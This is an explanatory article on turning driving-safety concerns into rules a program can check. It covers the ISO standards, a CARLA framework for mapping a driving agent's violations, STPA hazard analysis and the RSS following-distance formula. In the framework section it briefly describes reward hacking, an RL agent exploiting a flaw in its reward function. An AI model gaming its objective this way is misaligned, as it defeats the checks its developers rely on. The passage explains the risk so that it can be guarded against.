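# How safety engineers and AI developers share safety rules when building driving agents

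## Safety engineers, AI developers and the rules they need to share

A driving agent is a program that uses observations of the road to choose a vehicle's actions. It learns at least part of its behaviour from recorded driving or from practice in simulation. Safety engineers and AI developers build these programs together. The engineers identify hazards, set safety requirements and argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, while the developers design, train and tune the learned parts. The two groups can connect their work through a shared specification, which is a single set of explicit safety rules that both groups read and change and that software tools can check.

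Safety engineers and AI developers can easily come to understand risk differently. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that internal teams at many organisations hold conflicting views of risk. Both worked at Edge Case Research, which advises makers of autonomous vehicles on safety, so they have some stake in the claim, but it is plausible. For example, a safety engineer writes "do not follow too closely" in a requirements document and an AI developer gives the agent a small penalty for short gaps, but nothing requires them to have the same distance in mind.

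### What safety engineers do

A safety engineer's work is largely analysis and writing, and it starts before there is a vehicle to test. An early task is to define the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the makers intend the system to drive. For example, a motorway in daylight and a city centre in snow are very different ODDs.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the next steps in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The engineers describe how the vehicle interacts with its surroundings, analyse the decisions it will have to make, and list the hazardous scenarios those decisions could lead to. They then specify how the vehicle must operate to control those scenarios, and break that specification into safety requirements for the whole vehicle and for its subsystems. Each requirement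 must trace back to one on the level above. The engineers also plan for situations where the vehicle is outside its ODD, and they collect evidence at every level that the design meets its requirements.

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), includes an example of a hazard analysis. A car is on a highway when its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The analysis separates the circumstance that set off the mistake (the "triggering condition") from the weakness it exposed, which here is poor object classification. The team can then ask how often the circumstance arises and how badly people could get hurt, since risk in this field combines the probability of harm with its severity.

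The end product is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Wagner and Carlan divide it into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the reasoning that links the two. Engineers split each large claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them.

### The driving agent and how it learns

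A driving agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation (camera images, radar readings, the car's speed) and chooses an action (steer, brake, accelerate), which the vehicle carries out. The road then looks slightly different, and the loop begins again. An agent that does this ten times a second in a car travelling at 108 km/h makes a decision every three metres.

Developers often divide the loop into perception, planning and control. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes how learned models can handle perception and planning while conventional algorithms handle control. Other companies train a single network to do most of the job. Tesla, for instance, uses an end-to-end strategy based on camera data, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024).

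Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The aim is to find the way of choosing actions that gives the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The developer writes the reward function, which might, for example, give one point for every ten metres of progress and subtract a hundred for a collision. This function has to capture everything the developer wants from the agent. The example has no penalty for following too closely, so an agent that drives two metres behind a lorry and happens not to crash loses no reward.

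In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy recorded expert driving. The simplest version pairs each recorded observation with the human driver's action. Training then adjusts the agent's parameters to bring its predicted actions close to the driver's, for example by minimising the average squared difference. The developer doesn't need a reward function, but the agent also learns any habits in the recordings, such as tailgating. Small errors can also compound, because a car that drifts slightly from the recorded situations reaches ones where the agent has fewer examples to copy and makes more errors.

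(The word "policy" is a small trap here. AI developers use it for the trained agent's way of turning observations into actions, whatever that turns out to be. ISO defines a driving policy as the strategy and rules that say which actions are acceptable. One is a description of what the car does and the other of what it may do.)

### What AI developers do

AI developers spend much of their week on data and training runs. They gather and label driving data, write or adjust the reward function, choose the type and size of network, start a training run, and read the scores. If the scores are not good enough, they change something and train again. This work produces a dataset, a reward function if the method needs one, a trained model, and a table of test results.

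Tesla has automated much of this cycle in its "data engine". According to Ullrich and colleagues, engineers train a first model on a starting dataset and install it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it makes predictions without driving. More than 200 automatic triggers look for discrepancies in its estimates of, for example, another vehicle's position or speed. When a trigger fires, the car can send back new data, which software labels automatically. The engineers then retrain the model, evaluate it, run unit tests and send out the new version in shadow mode.

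It's an effective way to find and correct a network's mistakes. But a company also needs a safety argument before it takes a model out of shadow mode and lets it control the car, and Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla had published nothing further on that step. Better scores from the loop are not enough to make that argument. A score for one component may be weak evidence about the vehicle, and Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that a fixed pass mark on each component's metric can create false confidence. They want safety engineers, AI specialists and people who know the application to judge such evidence together.

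### The V-shaped process and why a learned agent strains it

The car industry commonly organises development as a V, according to *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Down the left arm, engineers break the system into subsystems and components and write requirements for each. At the bottom, they build the parts. Up the right arm, they test single units, then subsystems, then the complete vehicle, each against the requirements written at the same level on the left. Verification means checking that the product meets its requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones.

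For a conventional cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the vehicle requirement might be a two-second gap. This leads to a requirement that the radar measure the gap to within a metre, and another that the software brake when the gap is below target. A programmer writes the braking line, a reviewer can point to it, and a tester writes a test for it. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, describes the V model this way, with each type of test tied to a design or requirement document.

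In a learned agent, nobody writes the line of code that controls braking. Training sets a very large number of parameters, which together produce the braking. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that developers don't choose those values directly, and that the models are often too complex for a person to follow how they reach a decision. Mid-level tests therefore have no design document to check the agent against. In slides on the same subject, Koopman and Wagner describe the requirements and high-level design of an autonomous system as implicit in its training data. They add that tests of algorithms with an element of chance aren't repeatable.

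More testing only partly makes up for this. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, a car can meet such varied situations that a cautious statistical estimate of its behaviour would take an impractical number of test samples. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats failure as inherent in machine learning, because a trained model must generalise to cases that were not in its training data. It proposes using each failure as a clue to what is wrong with the requirements or the assumptions behind them.

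Engineers haven't abandoned the V-model. Ullrich and colleagues consider its classical form only partly suitable for systems that contain AI, and they propose an iterative version that makes data part of the process. Hawkins and colleagues keep both arms of the V and refer to separate guidance for the machine-learned components. Both approaches change the top of the V less than the middle. Safety engineers and AI developers can share rules at the top, where a requirement such as "keep a safe gap" concerns what the vehicle does on the road. A tester can check that without knowing whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the braking.

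### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. For example, a radar might freeze and keep reporting a gap of 40 metres. Engineers who apply the standard assume that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, because the specification is incomplete or because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. One of its examples is an adaptive cruise control that leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front because following distance was not fully specified.

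ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production road vehicles, particularly the danger that a trained model's errors or inadequate outputs make the vehicle behave unsafely. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use in a safety argument. It covers machine learning in general and omits the details of particular methods.

UL 4600 gives makers of autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision guidance on building a safety case. The standard is technology-neutral and non-prescriptive, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Companies establish conformance through self-assessment and independent assessment.

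These four standards mostly cover process and argument, so a company can follow all of them and still have to write its own rule for the gap. ISO lists both 21448 and 8800 as due for revision.

### From a concern to a rule

"Do not follow too closely" is a safety concern, meaning a danger stated in ordinary words. Safety engineers and AI developers would all accept it, but no program can decide whether a given drive complied with it, because "too closely" is undefined. The limit could be set in metres or in seconds, and the choice matters because thirty metres is a little over two seconds at 50 km/h but only nine tenths of a second at 120 km/h. The limit might also need to change in rain. If another car cuts in and halves the gap, the agent might be at fault immediately, or only if it fails to drop back within a certain time, which would also need to be defined.

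A safety rule is a condition on the vehicle's behaviour precise enough for a program to decide whether the vehicle met it. An example is "The gap to the vehicle ahead is always at least 30 metres." This rule is bad for a city, where it would forbid queueing at a traffic light, but more plausible in an ODD limited to free-flowing motorway traffic at moderate speed. Where it is a bad rule, anyone can see why and propose a change. A violation is a recorded case in which the agent broke a safety rule, often with a measure of how badly. For example, the record might include that the gap fell to 24 metres and stayed below 30 for a second and a half.

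Schnitzer and colleagues, whose case study is a driverless regional train, use a similar pair of ideas. Evidence must be able to show whether their "verifiable requirement" is true or false. Their "AI safety concern" is narrower than a safety concern as defined here, because it covers only weaknesses of the AI itself, such as unreliable behaviour in fog.

Once a rule exists, the two groups can use it in four ways:

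- As a training signal. The developer subtracts reward whenever the gap drops below the limit, or removes the tailgaters from the recordings that the agent learns to copy.
- As a runtime check. A separate component compares the agent's chosen action with the rule before the vehicle carries it out, and brakes if the action would break it.
- As a test criterion. Testers run the agent through many simulated drives and a program counts the violations.
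- As a claim in the safety case. "The vehicle keeps a safe gap throughout its ODD" becomes a statement that the safety engineer has to support, with the test results and the records from the road as evidence.

One wording may not suit all four equally well. A training algorithm can learn more from "six metres short" than from "broken", whereas the claim in a safety case needs a definite yes or no. The measurements differ too. ISO observes that a complete and true picture of a traffic scene exists only in simulation, and that on the road both sensors and human drivers work from an incomplete and possibly mistaken one. A simulated test can use the real gap, say 29 metres, and record a violation. In the same situation on the motorway, the radar might report 31 metres, and the runtime check would let the car carry on. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much margin to leave for that error.

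## A framework in which safety engineers set constraints and developers plug in agents

Before a team can use a safety rule as a test criterion, it needs software that checks the rule while an agent drives and lets safety engineers and developers each add their own work. *A Framework for Safety Violation Identification and Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (Heinzmann, Shafaei and colleagues, 2019) describes such a tool. The safety engineer enters constraints, the developer plugs in an agent, and the software runs the agent through a simulated town and maps where it broke the constraints. Four of the five authors worked at the Technical University of Munich and one at BMW. They chose this design because they believe developers know too little about safety concepts and safety engineers know too little about autonomous driving, though they offer no survey or interviews to support this.

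They also wanted a better measure than the ones companies were using, such as kilometres without an accident or the number of times a safety driver had to take over. These measures can miss dangerous driving, since a car could tailgate for a thousand kilometres without an accident or a takeover.

### The simulator and the two interfaces

The framework runs on CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). A server runs the simulated town, and a separate program controls the car by sending steering, throttle and brake commands. The program receives camera images and exact measurements. These include the car's position and speed, the accumulated impact of its collisions, the fraction of its footprint that overlaps the opposite lane or the sidewalk, and the position and dimensions of every other vehicle and pedestrian. These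 measurements make the gap to the car ahead simple to calculate, with no radar error to allow for.

AI developers use the agent interface to connect a trained agent, which then drives as it would in any other CARLA experiment. The safety engineer doesn't need to understand the agent's network.

Safety engineers use the safety constraint interface. Heinzmann and colleagues start from "safety measures", which are precautions or codes of behaviour that avoid unnecessary risk, such as traffic rules and advice on defensive driving. They chose these because they are quantifiable, so a program can work out whether a driver is speeding or tailgating. The engineer gives each measure a severity level, and the software treats the measure as a constraint, the paper's term for a safety rule. Breaking a constraint triggers a violation.

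This arrangement keeps the rules separate from the agent's training. Heinzmann and colleagues worry about reward hacking, where an RL agent collects a lot of reward without doing its job by exploiting a mistake in the reward function. Separate constraints give some protection, because the framework records a violation whenever the car breaks one, even if the agent is exploiting the reward function. The constraints also work for an imitation agent.

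### Initiation, execution and analysis

In the first stage, initiation, the developer supplies the agent and the safety engineer supplies the constraints, including any numbers they need. Someone also has to configure the simulator and decide how long the test should run. Heinzmann and colleagues say in one passage that the developer chooses the number of iterations, and in another that the safety engineer does. The inconsistency is small, but the choice matters because a longer test is more likely to expose a bad agent.

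In the second stage, execution, the agent drives until it meets a stopping condition, such as a total distance driven. During the drive, the software checks the current situation against each constraint. For example, if the car is travelling at 36 km/h (ten metres a second) and the engineer has set a two-second gap, the car should be at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If it is 14 metres behind, the software records a violation with its type, its location and information about the situation. The software does not notify the agent, which continues driving.

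In the third stage, analysis, the software groups the stored violations by type, severity and location. To group them by location, it divides the map into square tiles, whose size the user can choose, and assigns each violation to a tile. It presents the results as text, a map with the worst places highlighted, or an overlay in the simulator. Safety engineers and developers see the same results. A safety engineer might notice that most of the lane violations are at one bend, and a developer could then check what the agent's camera shows there.

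### Constraints on collisions, lanes and following distance

The collision constraint covers contact with vehicles, pedestrians and other objects such as trees. A collision's severity depends on its type and on factors such as speed and who was involved. The aim is to prevent all collisions or, failing that, to accept light damage to a car rather than heavy damage and casualties.

The lane constraint requires the car to stay in its own lane. Heinzmann and colleagues class leaving it, whether for the sidewalk or another lane, as a major violation. They acknowledge that drivers sometimes have good reason to do this, such as overtaking on a two-lane road or getting past an accident, but they describe no exceptions. An agent that carefully steered around a broken-down lorry would apparently commit a major violation.

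The safety engineer enters the following distance as a number of seconds. Heinzmann and colleagues note that legislators don't define an appropriate gap exactly even for human drivers, and that most countries rely on rules of thumb, such as the two-second rule and "half the speedometer". At 100 km/h, the first requires about 56 metres and the second 50 metres. "Half the speedometer" equals 1.8 seconds at any speed.

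A limit in seconds lets a car queue at a traffic light, since a stationary car travels zero metres in two seconds. But the rule is still crude because it ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car doing 50 km/h satisfies it when 28 metres behind a stationary lorry, even though the car will hit the lorry in two seconds unless it brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formulas for safe distances, takes both vehicles' speeds into account. Heinzmann and colleagues also don't describe a grace period for an agent when another driver cuts in and halves its gap.

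### Scoring the map

The scoring formula is meant to direct attention to the worst places. Each violation v has a weight m(v) that depends on its severity:

- negligible: 1
- minor: 2
- major: 4
- hazardous: 8
- catastrophic: 16

Heinzmann and colleagues link these levels to the severity classes in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, with S0 covering both negligible and minor violations and S3 covering catastrophic ones. The doubling means that one catastrophic violation counts as much as four major ones. It is a convention, and the numbers aren't derived from injury data.

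For each tile s, the software adds up the weights of all the violations there to get a sum xₛ. It then standardises the sums, so that each tile's score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average:

scoreₛ = (xₛ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of all the tile sums and σ is their standard deviation. If every tile has the same sum, σ is zero and the software gives them all a score of zero.

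Suppose there are four tiles. In the first, which contains a junction, the agent has one catastrophic collision (16) and leaves its lane twice (4 each), for a total of 24. The second tile has one minor violation (2), the third has one major violation (4), and the fourth has two negligible ones (1 each, for a total of 2). The mean is 32 / 4 = 8. The differences from the mean are 16, −6, −4 and −6. Their squares average 86, so the standard deviation is about 9.3. The first tile scores (24 − 8) / 9.3, or about 1.7, and the other three score about −0.6, −0.4 and −0.6.

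The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction reversed, as μ − xₛ, which would give the junction a score of −1.7. Heinzmann and colleagues can't have meant this, because they say a score below zero indicates fewer violations than average and a score above zero indicates an interesting situation. Subtracting the mean from the tile's sum fits their description.

These scores are relative to the agent's own average. If the agent committed ten times as many violations of every kind in every tile, the sums would be 240, 20, 40 and 20, but the scores would stay the same. A developer can therefore use the scores to decide where to look first, but a safety engineer needs the violation counts to judge whether an agent is safe or which of two agents is safer.

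The formula also leaves out how often the agent passed through each tile. A tile with ten minor violations in 500 passes gets a higher score than one with five minor violations in five passes, although the agent broke a rule every time it entered the second tile. Dividing each sum by the number of passes would fix this. The result also depends on whether tiles without violations count towards the average. Adding twelve of them to the example raises the junction's score from 1.7 to 3.8.

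Other scoring systems for CARLA combine everything into one number for the whole drive. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, uses an infraction penalty factor of 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is that type's coefficient. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. One collision with another vehicle lowers the factor from 1 to about 0.59.

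The CARLA Leaderboard organisers replaced their earlier exponential formula because entrants were working out the best moment to stop the car. The organisers explain that driving on risked a higher penalty than staying still. Developers will optimise for whatever formula decides their rank, so choosing that formula is partly a safety decision.

A single number can also hide which rule an agent broke. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven agents in a corridor between two parked cars, which in some versions was too narrow to pass. In those versions, one agent that drove through anyway and hit the cars averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the agents that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A safety engineer would want the opposite ranking. The Munich framework is better in this respect because it records each violation and can map each type separately.

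### Two agents, with and without traffic

Heinzmann and colleagues tried the framework on an RL agent and an imitation agent. The RL agent came from the original CARLA work. Its reward, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues print it, has five terms:

- plus 1,000 for each kilometre of progress towards the goal
- plus 0.05 for each km/h of increase in speed
- minus 0.00002 for each unit of added collision damage
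- minus 2 times any increase in the fraction of the car that overlaps the sidewalk
- minus 2 times any increase in the fraction that overlaps the opposite lane

None of these terms concerns following distance, and the lane term is weak. The agent gains 1,000 points per kilometre of progress, or one point per metre, and loses only two points for moving entirely into the opposite lane. It loses nothing more for staying there, and it gets the two points back when it returns to its own lane.

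The imitation agent, an improved version of another agent from the CARLA work, had learned from recorded human driving. Heinzmann and colleagues considered it much better at navigating and more aware of other road users, though it had trouble with right of way.

The agents had to drive 100 km on routes that ran straight from start to destination but included intersections. The test used a distance instead of a time limit so that it wouldn't penalise an agent for driving faster and meeting more critical situations per hour. In the runs with traffic, the town contained 100 other cars and 40 pedestrians. The distance constraint required a two-second gap to the vehicle ahead, so it didn't apply in the runs without traffic.

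| Run | Minutes | Episodes | Collisions | Distance violations | Lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no traffic | 243 | 586 | 71 | – | 10,109 |
| RL, traffic | 286 | 1,201 | 626 | 17,418 | 17,332 |
| Imitation, no traffic | 327 | 641 | 29 | – | 5,758 |
| Imitation, traffic | 437 | 836 | 154 | 14,116 | 4,951 |

The imitation agent had fewer violations than the RL agent in every category, but both drove badly. If each run covered the full 100 km, the RL agent hit something about every 160 metres in traffic and the imitation agent about every 650 metres.

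Without traffic, the violations were concentrated in one part of the map. Only 19 of the RL agent's 71 fell outside it, and the imitation agent had no collisions or lane violations anywhere else. (Heinzmann and colleagues call the 71 "violations", but the figure matches the number of collisions, and the same run included 10,109 lane violations.) The researchers found no obvious cause. Because the two agents learned in such different ways, the explanation may lie in the road layout or the simulator, or the routes may have passed through that area more often. Safety engineers and developers could usefully investigate this pattern together, and a total for the whole town would not have revealed it. With traffic, the imitation agent's collisions spread across the map and new hot spots appeared.

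The results for following distance are less clear. In traffic, the imitation agent had 75% fewer collisions than the RL agent but only 19% fewer distance violations. It also drove more slowly, averaging about 14 km/h compared with 21 km/h, so it typically needed a shorter gap to comply. At these speeds, a two-second gap is only 8 to 12 metres, so the experiment shows little about how either agent would follow a lorry on a motorway.

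### What counts as one violation

The RL agent committed 17,418 distance violations in 286 minutes, an average of slightly more than one per second. The software must have counted long stretches of tailgating many times. In their own experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues capped each violation at two seconds, so a car on the sidewalk for ten seconds committed five violations. Under their rule, a 286-minute run could contain at most 8,580 violations of any one type of lasting violation. Heinzmann and colleagues evidently counted at shorter intervals, but they don't state the interval.

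If the software counts a major lane violation several times in a few seconds, a brief drift over the line can outweigh a fatal crash in the severity-weighted score. In the RL agent's run without traffic, the 71 collisions would contribute 71 × 16 = 1,136 points even if all were catastrophic, while the 10,109 major lane violations would contribute 10,109 × 4 = 40,436. A map of the combined score would therefore show almost nothing but lane violations. The separate maps for each type avoid this problem, as would counting each continuous violation once and recording how long it lasted.

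The collision count has a different weakness in that it combines collisions with pedestrians, cars and walls. In the hardest task that Dosovitskiy and colleagues set in their training town, their RL agent drove 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 6.35 km for their imitation agent, but the RL agent was far worse at avoiding cars and static objects. Which agent is safer depends on how each type of collision is weighted by severity, so a table with a single column for collisions can't show it. Heinzmann and colleagues note that the table could be extended with the type of collision.

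They also found clusters of lane or distance violations near clusters of collisions, and they take this as evidence that keeping one's lane and distance affects safety. That's surely true, but the maps are weak evidence for it, because a busy junction would produce more collisions and more violations. It would be more convincing to check whether the agent was following too closely in the seconds before each crash. In other places they found clusters of violations without any collisions. They suggest that either the constraints were too strict or the test was too short to produce a crash, and a safety engineer and a developer could easily disagree about which.

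### More recent agents and tools

The 2019 agents' scores are now only of historical interest, because newer agents tested in CARLA drive much better. These include TransFuser v6, which Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues trained by imitation in *LEAD* (2025), and DRIFT, a camera-to-control agent with a small language model that Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues presented in *DRIFT* (2026). Both score above 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. However, Sahu, Panda and colleagues found in *Safe2Drive* (2026) that the score of a version of TransFuser v6 fell from 94.70 to 39.95 on routes with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. RL also remains an active field in CARLA. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon surveyed around 100 papers in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and listed safety guarantees among the persistent challenges.

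Connecting an agent has also become easier. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) presents a tool with nine trained agents that a tester can place in any CARLA scenario. The tester names an agent, a vehicle and a route, and the tool returns the agent's next action. The tool resembles the developer's half of the Munich framework but has no equivalent of the safety engineer's half, so testers have to write their own checks.

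### Limits of the framework

The Munich framework detects violations but does not prevent them. When the agent drives too close to the car ahead, the software records the violation and the agent keeps going, whereas a shield would replace the agent's action with a safer one. The framework also does not change the agent's training. The developer has to look at the map, work out why the agent fails there, and decide what to do.

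The experiment also used only three rules, although Heinzmann and colleagues discuss speed limits and right of way as well. For comparison, they cite 28 competencies that the US road safety agency NHTSA said an automated car should have, such as merging at low speed and navigating roundabouts, and 18 more that Waymo added. They point out that these lists don't define appropriate or critical behaviour, which is the hard part of turning a competency into a constraint. Their framework doesn't automate that work either. The safety engineer can enter "two seconds" as a safe distance, but someone first has to decide on that figure.

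The experiment was enough to expose agents that crashed every few hundred metres, but 100 km would be very little evidence that a competent agent rarely crashes. It showed that the software can find and locate violations, and its ranking of the two agents agrees with the findings of Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

The larger claim that the framework helps safety engineers and developers work together remains untested. Heinzmann and colleagues studied two agents and no people, and they leave evaluating the framework from each group's perspective to future work. They did not observe whether a safety engineer could set up constraints without a developer's help, or whether the two would agree on what a map meant. The division of labour still looks worth copying, because it lets a safety engineer test for behaviour the developer never trained the agent to produce, as happened here with the two-second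 gap.

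## Turning a safety concern into a rule a program can check

A safety engineer who enters a two-second gap into the Munich framework has already decided which harm the gap should prevent, what a program should measure and how large the gap should be. Engineers can make these decisions in order, starting with the harm and ending with a formula.

### From a loss to a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers the early part of turning a safety concern into a checkable rule. Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control of a system, so looking for broken components isn't enough. The method suits driving agents because an agent can tailgate while every part of the car works as designed.

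In the first of its five steps, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would keep the system out of those hazards. For a car following another, the losses might be injury to people in either car and damage to the cars. The hazard is that the car is too close to the one ahead to stop without hitting it.

According to *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a hazard in STPA must be a state of the whole system that the engineers want to prevent, and it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A frozen radar doesn't qualify because it is a fault in one component, and fog doesn't because it is part of the environment. Nor does driving at 108 km/h, which a car has to do on a motorway to be useful. Hazards that meet these criteria describe what the vehicle does on the road, so AI developers can understand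 them without training in safety engineering.

Engineers can often write a constraint by stating the opposite of a hazard. If the hazard is that the car follows too closely, the constraint is that it must always keep enough distance to stop without hitting the vehicle ahead. If the car breaks this constraint, a second one requires it to detect that the gap is too short and restore it.

In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The agent commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the radar reports the new gap to the agent. The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, of which STPA has four types. For braking, they might be:

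- The agent doesn't brake when the car ahead slows down.
- The agent brakes hard when nothing is ahead, and the car behind runs into it.
- The agent brakes too late.
- The agent releases the brake while the car ahead is still slowing.

A rule about the gap to the vehicle ahead would not detect needless braking, as in ISO's example of a car that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The team would need another rule for that.

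The fourth step is to ask why each unsafe action might occur. The agent might brake too late because the radar overestimates the gap, or because the agent's training included few stationary lorries. In the fifth step, the engineers write requirements to prevent these actions.

### STPA for agents that learn

The second step is hard with a learned agent because a single network may turn camera images into brake commands, with no separate parts for an engineer to draw in the control structure.

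Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the task into phases. They train the agent on the whole task and then test it on one phase at a time, varying conditions such as sensor noise, control delays and wind to see where it starts to fail. They use the failures to change the reward function or the practice conditions, retrain the agent and repeat the analysis.

Their case study is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. One hazard is that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. As with the following distance, a second constraint requires the drone to detect a breach and avoid a collision. They evaluate the agent with a penalty of −5 × (D − d) / D, where D is the minimum separation and d is the distance that the drone's laser sensor measures. The agent therefore loses one point when it flies 0.20 metres from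 a tree.

They trained the agent for 20 million steps and reported how often it got past an obstacle in different winds:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Without wind, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to evasive maneuvers that were too weak or too strong.

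The most useful finding is that the drone still broke the minimum separation with one tree and no wind, even though it always reached its target. The success rate alone would not have shown this.

Senczyszyn and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training. The agent broke a safety constraint in the easiest condition, and a 95% success rate means one run in twenty failed. Even if all 20 of 20 runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also retrained the agent with practice in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they don't report whether it improved.

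Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the analysis to the network's internal structure and its developers' work. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts and classified only two as covering both development and operation. They consider this a gap because the training data, the reward function or the network's design may cause a failure. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds the developers' choices to the control structure and breaks the network down into its layers.

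One study applies DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency braking system that uses RL. Ordinary STPA would find that the system might fail to send the right braking signal. DeepSTPA also identifies possible causes, including an incomplete reward function, badly chosen training settings, and an image-processing layer that discards too much detail. The RL agent that Heinzmann and colleagues tested also had an incomplete reward function, with no term for following distance.

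Some of the resulting requirements are too vague for a program to check. For example, Qi and colleagues want developers to balance exploration (trying new actions) with exploitation (repeating actions that have worked). This is standard advice for RL, but a program couldn't check whether a developer had followed it without a more precise definition. The comparison with ordinary STPA is also weak. They rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive but slower and more difficult, based on their own qualitative judgement. They did not test whether the analysis made the braking system safer.

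RL-STPA looks like the better source of shared rules, since safety engineers and AI developers can both read a limit on separation or wind speed. DeepSTPA could still give developers a good checklist for their own work.

### A formula for the safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a formula for the constraint on following distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They consider a reasonable worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond and might be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at no less than a certain rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't collide in this case.

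Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The required gap D is:

D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, D is zero. The formula has four terms:

- vρ is the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if its speed stays the same.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at its maximum rate a during that time.
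- (v + aρ)² / (2b) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has now reached, where b is the minimum rate at which it will brake.
- u² / (2B) is the braking distance of the front car, where B is the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for. The formula subtracts this term because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the required gap is:

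25 + 1 + 27² / 8 − 25² / 16 ≈ 78 metres

If the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is much shorter:

12.5 + 0.25 + 26² / 12 − 25² / 16 ≈ 30 metres

The two-second rule gives 50 metres in both cases.

For a car approaching a stationary lorry at 50 km/h, RSS with the first set of values requires a gap of about 46 metres, compared with 28 under the two-second rule. When both vehicles are stationary, the same values require only 1.5 metres, so the agent can still queue at a traffic light.

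The proof relies on the gap continuing to shrink, once the rear car is the faster one, until both cars stop. The smallest gap is then either at the beginning or at the end, and D is large enough to prevent a collision at the end. The proof only works if the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car. A sports car behind a loaded lorry could hit it midway through braking, even if the formula gives it enough room to stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds a term for such cases. The rear car has the weaker brakes in both worked examples, so they don't need the extra term.

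RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap is too short. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If another driver cuts in and the gap briefly falls below D, the agent still complies with RSS if it responds this way. RSS has a separate principle against cutting in recklessly, which applies to the other driver.

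Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this part of RSS. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this is useful in practice because a program can check a condition on the current positions and speeds, and the proof connects that condition to future safety.

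### Parameters and safety judgements

The gap fell from 78 metres to 30 without any change to the formula. Shortening the response time alone would have reduced it to 58 metres, and harder braking alone would have reduced it to 48. A safety engineer could approve "the RSS distance" with the first set of values in mind while a developer programs the second, and both could believe they were following the same rule. The proof is valid for either set, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

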